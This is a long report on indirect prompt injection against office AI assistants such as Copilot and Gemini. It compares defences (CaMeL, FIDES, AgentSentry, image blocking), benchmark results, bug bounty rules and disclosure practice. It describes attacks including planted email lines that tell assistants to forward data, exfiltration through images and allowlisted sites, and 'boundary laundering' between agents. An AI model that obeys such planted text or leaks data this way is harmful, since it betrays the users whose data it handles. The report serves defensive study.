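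Delimiting made almost no difference on the two OpenAI models and helped slightly on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The classifier reduced attacks on all three, but it intervened in more than 60% of the ordinary tasks, which would make an office assistant very irritating to use. The researchers didn't test Prompt Shields, so it might do better or worse.

Tool Filter blocked most attacks on both OpenAI models with little or no harm to ordinary work. On Qwen3-Max it blocked every attack but also stopped the assistant from doing almost anything else. A vendor that adopted it because of the GPT-4o results could have made its own assistant nearly useless. Attack success rates don't measure this harm, so a test of whether a defence works across vendors must also check how well the assistant does ordinary work.

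### Permissions and confirmation

A vendor can enforce least privilege more reliably in ordinary code than by asking a model which tools it needs. If a user asks for a summary of their mail, the product can give the model tools for reading mail and none for sending it. Any vendor can adopt this rule, but it can't help when the task and the attack need the same tool, such as when the user asks for a reply and the attack also needs to send email.

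User confirmation limits the damage from a successful injection by asking the user to approve a message before the assistant sends it. Microsoft (2025) includes user consent in its list of defences, and Google extended confirmation to more sensitive actions after the study by Nassi and colleagues. Vendors can easily adopt it because it doesn't depend on the model. The main problem is fatigue, since people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

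In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest asking the user for approval only when an action is risky. Reading a calendar would need no approval, moving a file within the user's own account would need a quick confirmation if untrusted text were involved, and sending an email outside the company would need stronger approval. The scheme is sensible, but they work for a security company and didn't test it on an assistant.

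The risk of an action also depends on its details. Adding "soup" to Ingrid's own calendar is harmless, but inviting the caterer to the event could expose whatever the assistant wrote in it. Confirmation won't stop an image from loading when the assistant displays its answer, because most products don't treat displaying an answer as an action.

### How CaMeL handles an email task

A more ambitious approach is to stop untrusted text from influencing which actions an assistant takes. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper on such designs by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. These designs prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

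In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one that can use tools but sees only the user's request, and a second that reads untrusted text but has no tools. When reading mail, the second model could still return a false email address, and the assistant would then send a document to an attacker. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, corrects this weakness by also tracking where each piece of data came from.

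Suppose Ingrid asks her assistant to check her three latest emails and, if one asks for a meeting, to put it in her calendar. One email is from the caterer, who has added a line asking AI assistants to forward a rival's quote. CaMeL would work through the task as follows:

1. The planning model receives Ingrid's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches three emails, checks for a meeting request and, if there is one, extracts the details and creates an event.
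2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and tags them with their source and the people allowed to read them. Security engineers call these tags capabilities.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the emails and answers the program's questions. The interpreter tags the answers as coming from the emails, and the planning model never sees them.
4. Before creating the event, the interpreter checks the tags against the calendar tool's policy. The policy might allow an event for Ingrid alone but require her approval to invite someone whose address came from an email.

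The caterer's request to forward mail fails even if the quarantined model tries to follow it, because the program has no forwarding step. But the caterer could ask for a meeting instead. Ingrid told the assistant to act on meeting requests, so CaMeL would create the event unless a policy or a confirmation step prevented it.

CaMeL doesn't depend on one vendor's models because it needs only a planning model that can write code. Its security policies are harder to move between vendors. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes them as Python functions that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls a tool, so a vendor with different tools or sharing rules would have to write its own. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people must also maintain these policies.

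### How FIDES handles the same task

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's research system. FIDES gives data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. If the assistant combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may receive the result, and the result is untrusted if either document is.

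Costa and colleagues use the meeting request as one of their examples. FIDES chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program in advance:

1. The planner receives Ingrid's request, which FIDES labels as trusted, and calls the tool that reads her email.
2. FIDES replaces the untrusted parts of the emails with variable names. The planner can refer to an email's body by name without seeing what it contains.
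3. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and restricts the answer to true or false.
4. The planner looks at the answer. If it is true, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the meeting details into a new variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading.
5. A policy engine checks the labels before the tool runs. A strict policy would block the event, because the planner has seen an answer that came from untrusted text. A looser policy would allow it, because a single true-or-false answer is unlikely to carry an injection.

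The caterer can therefore influence whether FIDES creates an event and what the event says, but can't add a step that forwards the quote. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack, but it requires correct labels. A vendor would have to decide, for example, when to trust a sender's address or a colleague's document.

### What the benchmarks found

In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an agent with no defence. FIDES let through 21 without its policy checks, about as many as Tool Filter, and none with them. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo recorded as successes but the researchers judged were not.

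Policy checks alone also stopped every attack. The advantage of FIDES was that it could do more ordinary work while keeping those checks:

| Simulated tasks | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, compared with 42% for policy checks alone and 84% for the undefended agent. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o, because o1 was better at working with variables.

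The finding of no successful attacks is a little less general than it sounds. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks targeted. This made the comparison clear, but a company wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would use. The researchers also didn't restrict answers to true or false in these tests, because they had found this unnecessary for most of the tasks.

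CaMeL has also performed very well on security, but estimates of how many tasks it completes vary widely. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also proposes a competing system, reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on one group of tasks with its policies switched on.

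The tests used different setups, and people may not configure a rival's system as well as their own when comparing the two. Even so, defences unavoidably make an assistant somewhat less useful for tasks that involve following instructions in a document. If Ingrid tells her assistant to pay an invoice using the details in an email, a rule against letting emails decide payments will block her legitimate request unless someone approves the details or decides that the email is trustworthy.

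Separating the plan from the data also takes more computing time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, a CaMeL-style design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and a FIDES-style design used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES-style planner reread the whole history before each step, while the CaMeL-style planner ran only once. The overhead in an email assistant could be quite different.

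### What planning systems don't prevent

FIDES treats the assistant's replies to its user as harmless and checks only its tool calls. Costa and colleagues point out that a hostile email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. Such an email could presumably also make the model produce the false security warnings that 0DIN and Permiso demonstrated, because those attacks needed no tool call. Tallam and Miller identify a similar gap in CaMeL. Neither design therefore fully defends against the attacks that have most clearly transferred between Copilot and Gemini.

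Both systems also assume that the user's request is genuine. SearchLeak presented the attacker's text as the user's request, so the planner would have accepted it. With either system, an observer might still learn something about private data from which tools the assistant calls or how many times it repeats a step.

Another weakness appears when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one searched a database and one sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack.

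The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because the text loses its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to the next.

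The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that the weakness rarely mattered in the benchmark's attacks, although the demonstration shows that it is real. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

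If a company connects agents from different vendors and Ingrid's assistant passes a summary to Tomas's, any labels on the text will be lost unless both products use a common format and trust each other's labels. The labels could be lost even if both vendors had adopted CaMeL.

### AgentSentry

AgentSentry lets the model read untrusted text, then tests whether that text caused the model's proposed action. Suppose Ingrid asks which emails need her attention, and the model proposes a calendar entry for soup. Before the tool runs, AgentSentry has the model decide again without the instruction in the caterer's email. If the model no longer proposes the entry, the instruction probably caused it.

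The full method compares up to four versions of the decision. Each version pairs either Ingrid's request or a standard prompt that checks the content for instructions with either the original content or a cleaned copy. None of these trial runs carries out an action. If the results point to an injection, AgentSentry removes the suspicious instruction and lets the assistant continue with the user's task. It also looks for changes over several steps, since an instruction may take effect long after the assistant reads it.

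Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on 949 AgentDojo cases with each of the three models in the earlier table and recorded no successful attacks. The true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as 0.39%, the upper end of their 95% confidence interval. The assistant completed an average of 76% of its tasks under attack, and AgentSentry intervened unnecessarily in only 2% to 5% of ordinary tasks. It worked with the same settings on models from OpenAI and Alibaba, so it transferred between vendors much better than Tool Filter did.

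AgentSentry was less effective in harder tests. In longer tasks, where injections had to remain effective over many steps or pass through memory, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The researchers also designed attacks specifically against AgentSentry. Nineteen of these worked on an undefended agent, and two still worked with the defence. Both supplied a false fact instead of an instruction, and AgentSentry isn't designed to detect false facts. The defence also increased the time an ordinary task took from 17 to 38 seconds.

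The researchers tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, a platform for running agents on a user's own computer, but not on Copilot or Gemini in Workspace. In the OpenClaw tests, which used invented emails, files and calendars, AgentSentry raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacks and in 2 of 60 harmless tasks. Because it must save the assistant's state and pause its actions, only the vendor could add it to an office suite, by building it into the software that runs the assistant.

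### How the image fix spread

Blocking outside images is the clearest case of a defence that carried over between vendors. After Johann Rehberger reported the image leak in Bing Chat in 2023, Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it. According to Embrace The Red, fixes soon followed for Claude, Google's Bard (now Gemini), GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and many other products.

The fix spread easily because it doesn't depend on how a model understands language. The leak relied on ordinary web behaviour that all these products shared, so each vendor could block it by stopping its product from loading images from unknown sites. This made the products only slightly less useful, because an assistant can usually summarise an email without displaying a picture from the sender's website.

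The idea of allowlisting spread between vendors, but each vendor still had to decide which sites to permit. Both EchoLeak and SearchLeak got data out through permitted Microsoft services. Rehberger later examined Copilot's allowlists and found entries for Microsoft's test systems and some that seemed to belong to individual employees. The lists also covered a Microsoft hosting service where customers could control their own addresses, and an allowlist doesn't keep data from outsiders if it includes a site they can control.

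The content security policy, the browser's allowlist, belongs to the page that hosts the assistant, so the protection could also change when Microsoft put the same assistant in another app. Rehberger argues that vendors who design assistants to be embedded should specify who is responsible for preventing data theft. Otherwise, a company could copy an assistant from one website to another and lose the protection without noticing. New features can have the same effect, as Copilot's web preview did by loading outside fonts.

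### Checking links and restricting network access

Rehberger reports that Google and OpenAI now check whether a web address is in a search index of public pages before their assistants load it automatically. An address that the assistant has just created to carry the rival's price won't be in the index, so the assistant won't load it. This check avoids some of the problems with allowlists because it doesn't require a list of trusted sites.

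The check makes large-scale theft much harder, though Rehberger has found that small amounts of data can still leak. Writing after his talk in 2026, he didn't think Copilot used a similar check yet and recommended that Microsoft adopt one. Microsoft owns Bing, so it already has a suitable index. A smaller vendor would have to build one or get access to somebody else's.

Index checks cover only web addresses, so vendors also need to restrict the other ways data can leave. The simplest rule is to block all outgoing connections from places that don't need them, such as the sandbox where an assistant runs code. Any vendor can do this, but must test that the block works, because ReLeak got data out of a Copilot sandbox that supposedly had no outgoing connections.

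Blocking network access doesn't stop leaks through features that are meant to share data. Miggo's attack on Gemini put private information in a calendar event, and a firm might need the same sharing settings for real meetings. Vendors can warn users before an outsider can see an event or file containing private data, but the right rules depend on each suite's sharing features.

### What the four companies have published

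The four companies have described similar kinds of defence:

| Company | Against obedience | Against data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Firmer system instructions, spotlighting, Prompt Shields | Blocking known methods of data theft |
| Google | Training, classifiers; tests of spotlighting | Detecting suspicious links, checking web addresses against an index |
| OpenAI | Training models to rank instructions | Image blocking, checking web addresses against an index |
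| Anthropic | More resistant models, added safeguards in Claude for Chrome | Image blocking |

These descriptions date from different years and cover different products, so a missing entry doesn't mean the company lacks that defence. They are also too general to show which product is safer. For example, Microsoft and Google both use classifiers, but one company's classifier could well catch attacks that the other's misses.

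Microsoft's list also includes limits on data access and research into new designs. In its 2026 post on recommendation poisoning, Microsoft reports that several behaviours previously reported in Copilot could no longer be reproduced, and presents this as evidence that its protections are improving. It may well be right, although Måløy's first payload for the Word worm also stopped working and a modified version then succeeded.

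### What a company with two suites can do

A firm that uses both Microsoft's and Google's office suites can't make the two assistants equally resistant to prompt injection, but it can limit what an attacker would gain from either. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it. The advice applies just as well to Google's suite.

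The firm could start with file permissions. Both assistants work with the user's access, so removing Ingrid's access to payroll files she doesn't need protects those files whichever assistant an attacker targets. The firm should also remove connections to outside accounts and services that staff don't use. Neither step requires the firm to predict how an attack will be worded.

An organisation could reduce the amount of outside text that reaches the assistants. In Google Calendar, it could automatically add only invitations from known senders. In Microsoft's suite, it should turn on the marking of external mail that Microsoft recommended after the Outlook flaw. Turning off an assistant's access to mail altogether would be safer, but few people would want an email assistant without that access.

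Where the products allow it, the firm should require confirmation in both suites before an assistant sends a message outside the company, shares a file or invites an outsider. It should also limit who can see calendar event details and who can download shared files. Setting names and exceptions will differ, so administrators need to compare what the settings do and not just copy a checklist from one suite to the other.

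Staff should check any security warning, phone number or new bank details in an assistant's summary through a route they already know, such as the company's own help desk. Technical controls can't replace this rule, which works against false output from either assistant, including output that involves no link or stolen data.

Finally, the firm could set up a test account in each suite and email both the same test attack, a harmless calendar request. It should repeat the test after a model change or major update, and also check that the assistants can still handle ordinary mail. If the appointment appeared in either calendar, the administrators would know that something needed fixing, though a failed attack wouldn't prove that either assistant was safe.

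## How findings are reported and fixed

Suppose the test appointment turns up in one of the firm's calendars. If the administrators published their finding that afternoon, attackers would learn about the flaw before the vendor could fix it. Security researchers therefore usually tell the vendor first and publish later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This works reasonably well for customers of the vendor that gets the report, but less well for customers of other vendors, who may not have been told about the flaw.

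### From a private report to a public one

The vendor first tries to reproduce the attack. Håkon Måløy, who found the Word worm, gave Microsoft's Security Response Center the steps, videos, his assumptions about the test environment and the exact prompts, according to En Klype Salt. The centre opened a case three days later, and Microsoft eventually confirmed the behaviour. Microsoft also asks researchers for the identifier of the Copilot conversation, presumably so its engineers can examine the chat even if the attack fails the next time.

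Vendors also have to sort real findings from worthless ones. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that on 1 October 2026 Google paused reports of flaws in its open-source products until the end of the year because it was receiving too many automated submissions, most of them invalid. The pause doesn't affect Google's programme for AI products, but it shows why vendors value a reliable demonstration. OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

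Next, the vendor rates the flaw's severity. Microsoft uses a label (critical, important, moderate or low) and a score out of 10, neither of which measures how often the attack succeeds. The label and score may not match. SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got the label "critical", according to Varonis's account on the Cloud Security Alliance website, but Microsoft scored it 6.5.

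After the fix, the flaw may get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which lets vendors, researchers and customers check that they are discussing the same flaw. The researcher usually publishes a write-up at about the same time.

### Why server-side fixes make comparison hard

Microsoft and Google run their assistants on their own servers, so they can protect every customer at once, but the fix also replaces the vulnerable version. Researchers can often reinstall an old version of a desktop program and repeat an attack on it years later. Outside researchers can't run the January 2025 version of Copilot to measure how often EchoLeak worked, or send the EchoLeak email to the version of Gemini from that month.

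A fair test of whether an attack works on both assistants has to take place before either vendor changes anything. The researcher has usually agreed to keep the finding private during that period, so other people can't run the test. If they try the attack after it is published and it fails on the second assistant, that may only be because the vendor has read about it and blocked it.

Outsiders often don't learn what the fix was. TechRadar could only speculate about how Microsoft had fixed CoSnitch, Varonis's attack on consumer Copilot. If Microsoft stopped links from running prompts automatically, other vendors could easily do the same. A filter that recognises Varonis's wording would be of little use to them, and might not protect Microsoft for long.

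### Which injection findings earn a bounty

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers consumer Copilot, and Microsoft ran a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and heise's *Google* describe Google's rules, and OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems in March. The main conditions for injection findings are:

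| Programme | What can qualify | What usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 17 February to 18 March 2026 | Critical or important flaws | Injections that harm only the attacker; categories for which Microsoft is investigating broad mitigations |
| Consumer Copilot | Critical, important or moderate flaws | The same, plus flaws in OpenAI's models |
| Google's AI products | Injections that the victim can't see and that change their account; theft of sensitive data | Injections that only affect content |
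| OpenAI's agents | Planted text that makes a victim's agent cause harm or leak data at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |

Only researchers at a Microsoft hacking event could claim the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty. Other findings may qualify under Microsoft's general policy. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*, that policy now covers all the company's products. The programmes for consumer Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot both offer up to $30,000, but data theft fits most naturally under "information disclosure", which pays at most $12,000 for the consumer product and $8,000 for the business one. The lower limit for the business product is odd, given how much company data it can reach.

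Google pays for some consequences of prompt injections, although SecurityWeek reports that the injections themselves are outside the scope of its programme. Heise's examples include a manipulated calendar entry that opens smart shutters, much like the attacks by Nassi and colleagues. The top awards for core Workspace apps are $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, before any bonus. A false security warning in an email summary doesn't clearly fit either category.

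OpenAI's 50% rule gives researchers a reason to report success rates, but that threshold is a poor measure of danger. An email that works one time in ten could still succeed against 100 of 1,000 recipients. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts researchers must make. Six successes in six attempts would put the usual 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%, while five in five would fall just short.

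ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports the further condition that a problem must have a clear set of recommended fixes. OpenAI says it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". The condition makes sense for a company that wants to buy bug fixes, but it could exclude a finding like Måløy's, where blocking one wording does not block the attack pattern itself.

Anthropic (2026) closed its old disclosure programme in May and now directs those reports to its bug bounty. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to break its rules whatever the request, so an injection that makes Claude add an unwanted calendar entry would not belong there.

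These programmes give researchers little reason to test whether an attack on one vendor's assistant works on another's. Microsoft excludes flaws "already known to the wider security community", so someone who reads about an attack on Gemini and gets it to work on Copilot can't be sure of payment. Microsoft might well treat it as a new Copilot flaw, but that is at its discretion. A researcher who finds that the attack fails on Copilot has nothing to submit. Mozilla's 0DIN is a partial exception because it covers several vendors' models under one price list, which includes $5,000 for putting harmful or misleading material into data that a model reads or produces.

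### Which findings get a CVE

The decision to pay a bounty is separate from the decision to assign a CVE. EchoLeak, the Outlook findings, SearchLeak and CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301, severity score 8.8) all received CVEs. The Hacker News found no entry for the Word worm when it searched the CVE website, the US National Vulnerability Database and Microsoft's security guide in July 2026.

This may be because a CVE best suits a specific flaw that the vendor fixed on a known date, whereas Måløy reported a general method that survived two fixes. But this is a guess, and Microsoft may have had other reasons. The server-side fixes don't explain the difference, because EchoLeak and CoSnitch had them too. The Word attack's reliance on a user action doesn't explain it either, since CoSnitch needed a click.

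A company that follows only CVEs would have missed the Word attack. The number of CVEs is also a poor way to compare vendors, because a vendor that assigns more of them may be more open about its flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid researchers for flaws in their coding agents and then kept quiet about them. Similar silence about office assistants could mislead customers comparing them.

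### Who tells the other vendors

A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several vendors usually has to report it to each one separately, using forms with different definitions and rules. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and consulted 49 experts. They classed eight of the systems as coordinating with other organisations in some way, but found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

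One vendor's product may run another vendor's model. Under the consumer Copilot rules, researchers should report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. The Microsoft 365 Copilot rules have no such instruction, although that product also runs on Claude. If an injection works in Excel only when Copilot uses Claude, it makes sense to report it to both Microsoft and Anthropic, because each company may not know whether the other has received the report.

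The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University exists partly to handle flaws that affect several vendors. It accepts reports about any company's system, and researchers can remain anonymous. CERT/CC contacts the vendors and can publish a single vulnerability note that lists each vendor's status and any statement from them. For ordinary software, customers can use the note to check whether a product is affected.

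A note about an office assistant would need more detail than "affected" or "not affected". A customer who read "Copilot: affected" wouldn't know which Copilot product, app or model was affected, and "Gemini: not affected" could mean that Google had tested the attack thoroughly or that it had tried only one payload. According to Longpre and colleagues, AI developers and researchers don't yet make full use of coordinators such as CERT/CC, and many AI researchers don't know these coordinators exist.

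In response, Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form, also called FLARE-AI. A researcher completes it once and can send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases. The form suggests recipients based on the systems the researcher lists as affected. This would save a lot of repeated work, but it can't establish that an untested assistant is affected. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers. They haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

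### CoSnitch and the products nobody tested

Varonis found the first part of CoSnitch by asking Copilot about its own defences. According to its answers, a link couldn't run a prompt without the user's approval. The researchers kept asking why, and its output eventually included a description of a supposedly disabled feature that turned out to work. They call this method "meta-hacking".

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) concludes that meta-hacking "applies to any agentic platform with a natural language interface". This is true in that anyone can ask any assistant how it works, but assistants often invent details about themselves, so the answers may be wrong or reveal no usable flaw. Varonis does not report trying the technique on another company's product.

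The sentence also comes at the end of a long account of data theft, so readers could easily think the theft would work elsewhere too. TechRadar summarized the article as "technique may affect other AI models". The article reasons that other models might be susceptible because CoSnitch isn't a bug in the code. But much of the attack depended on Copilot's product layer, which ran a prompt from a link and could fetch a web address containing private data. An assistant that lacks either one of these features would stop that chain, even if its model complied.

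Varonis could have written that it tested only consumer Copilot, that assistants with the same two features may be vulnerable, and that it hadn't checked which ones have them. That would have given other vendors something specific to check. The report could also have been clearer about which product was affected. Its opening describes CoSnitch as stealing data "from enterprises", but the attack was on Copilot Personal and would reach company data only if staff had put it there or connected a work account.

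Varonis's website also describes a later attack, RovoBlast, in which one click made Atlassian's assistant leak data. This could strengthen Varonis's case for transfer, because two one-click attacks on different vendors' products are better evidence of a shared pattern than a prediction is, though they don't establish that the products share a flaw.

### Publishing the class and withholding the payload

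Måløy withheld the Word worm's payload but described the attack before Microsoft had fully fixed it, arguing that "defenders cannot reduce exposure to a risk they are unaware of". A company that knows about the attack can stop staff from using outside files as sources for Copilot, even without the payload. Publishing the payload would have let people with very little skill attack a product that, according to The Next Web, has more than 30 million paid seats.

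Publishing a description helps attackers too, even without the payload. Someone with Måløy's skill could probably write a new payload from it, since he needed only a day to get past Microsoft's July fix. This is a reason to wait longer before publishing anything. It also means withholding the payload mainly stops less skilled attackers, which is still worthwhile because there are presumably many more of them.

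Without the payload, nobody else can check the result. An independent tester who had it could have settled the apparent disagreement between Måløy and Microsoft over the fixes. The Hacker News notes that neither has disclosed whether Microsoft's filters detect the payload.

Testing transfer is even harder. A researcher can read Måløy's description, write her own payload and try it in Google Docs. If it fails, Gemini may have resisted the attack, or her payload may have been bad. She can rule out a bad payload by getting it to work on Copilot first, but that means rebuilding the worm. She still cannot test whether Måløy's own text transfers.

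Varonis, by contrast, published working examples once Microsoft had fixed CoSnitch. Both researchers and attackers can now try them on other assistants, and the fix protects only Copilot's users. Varonis mentions notifying Microsoft but no other vendor. A researcher who believes that an attack works on many products has a strong reason to tell the other vendors before publishing the details.

A reasonable compromise would be to give the payload privately to the affected vendors and a few independent testers, then publish a harmless version that demonstrates the same attack pattern. CERT/CC could help choose the testers. The harmless version would be an imperfect substitute, because a filter might block a request to steal passwords but allow a harmless request made the same way.

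### How the published record can mislead

Many of the findings about Copilot and Gemini come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Varonis, for example, ends its CoSnitch report by offering readers a product demonstration and a free risk assessment. Microsoft confirmed and fixed most of the Copilot flaws described here, so this commercial interest isn't a good reason to dismiss the findings. It is more likely to affect which products the companies test and how broadly they describe the danger. Their claims about products they haven't tested therefore deserve more suspicion than their demonstrations.

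Vendors, by contrast, would like customers to think that a flaw was narrow, hard to exploit and already fixed. Outsiders usually can't check whether this is true.

Most failed attacks go unreported. Suppose ten researchers send the caterer's line to Tomas's assistant, and only one gets it to add soup to the calendar. She presents her result at a conference, and the other nine publish nothing. Anyone who reads only published work will conclude that the attack transfers.

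Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* provides rare data on what goes unpublished. In the programme's first year, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led to a change. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or problems that Google chose to accept, rather than failed attacks. The figures also leave out attempts that researchers never reported, so the share of all attempts that failed is unknown.

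A demonstration isn't evidence that criminals use an attack. The reports on EchoLeak, ReLeak, CoSnitch and the Word worm identify no real victims. The main exception in the evidence on assistants is recommendation poisoning, where Microsoft found links from real companies in email traffic.

A report that no attacks were found is more reassuring when whoever looked had good access to the evidence. Microsoft can search its own servers for signs of EchoLeak, but an outside firm such as Varonis sees much less. Varonis claims that CoSnitch's changes to memory left nothing that ordinary security tools would flag. If so, a victim's own firm could easily have missed them.

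### What a report should state

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model, its version, how the user reached it and where, yet most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. To judge whether an attack transfers, readers need a little more:

- the product, app, account type, model and settings that the researcher tested, with dates
- the exact payload, or who holds it if the researcher has withheld it, and every change made for another assistant
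- the number of attempts on each assistant and how many reached each stage, including assistants on which the attack failed
- the products that might be affected but that nobody tested, and which vendors the researcher told
- what each vendor changed and when, if known, and whether the original payload or a reworded one worked afterwards
- any evidence of real attacks, and whose records the researcher or vendor searched for it
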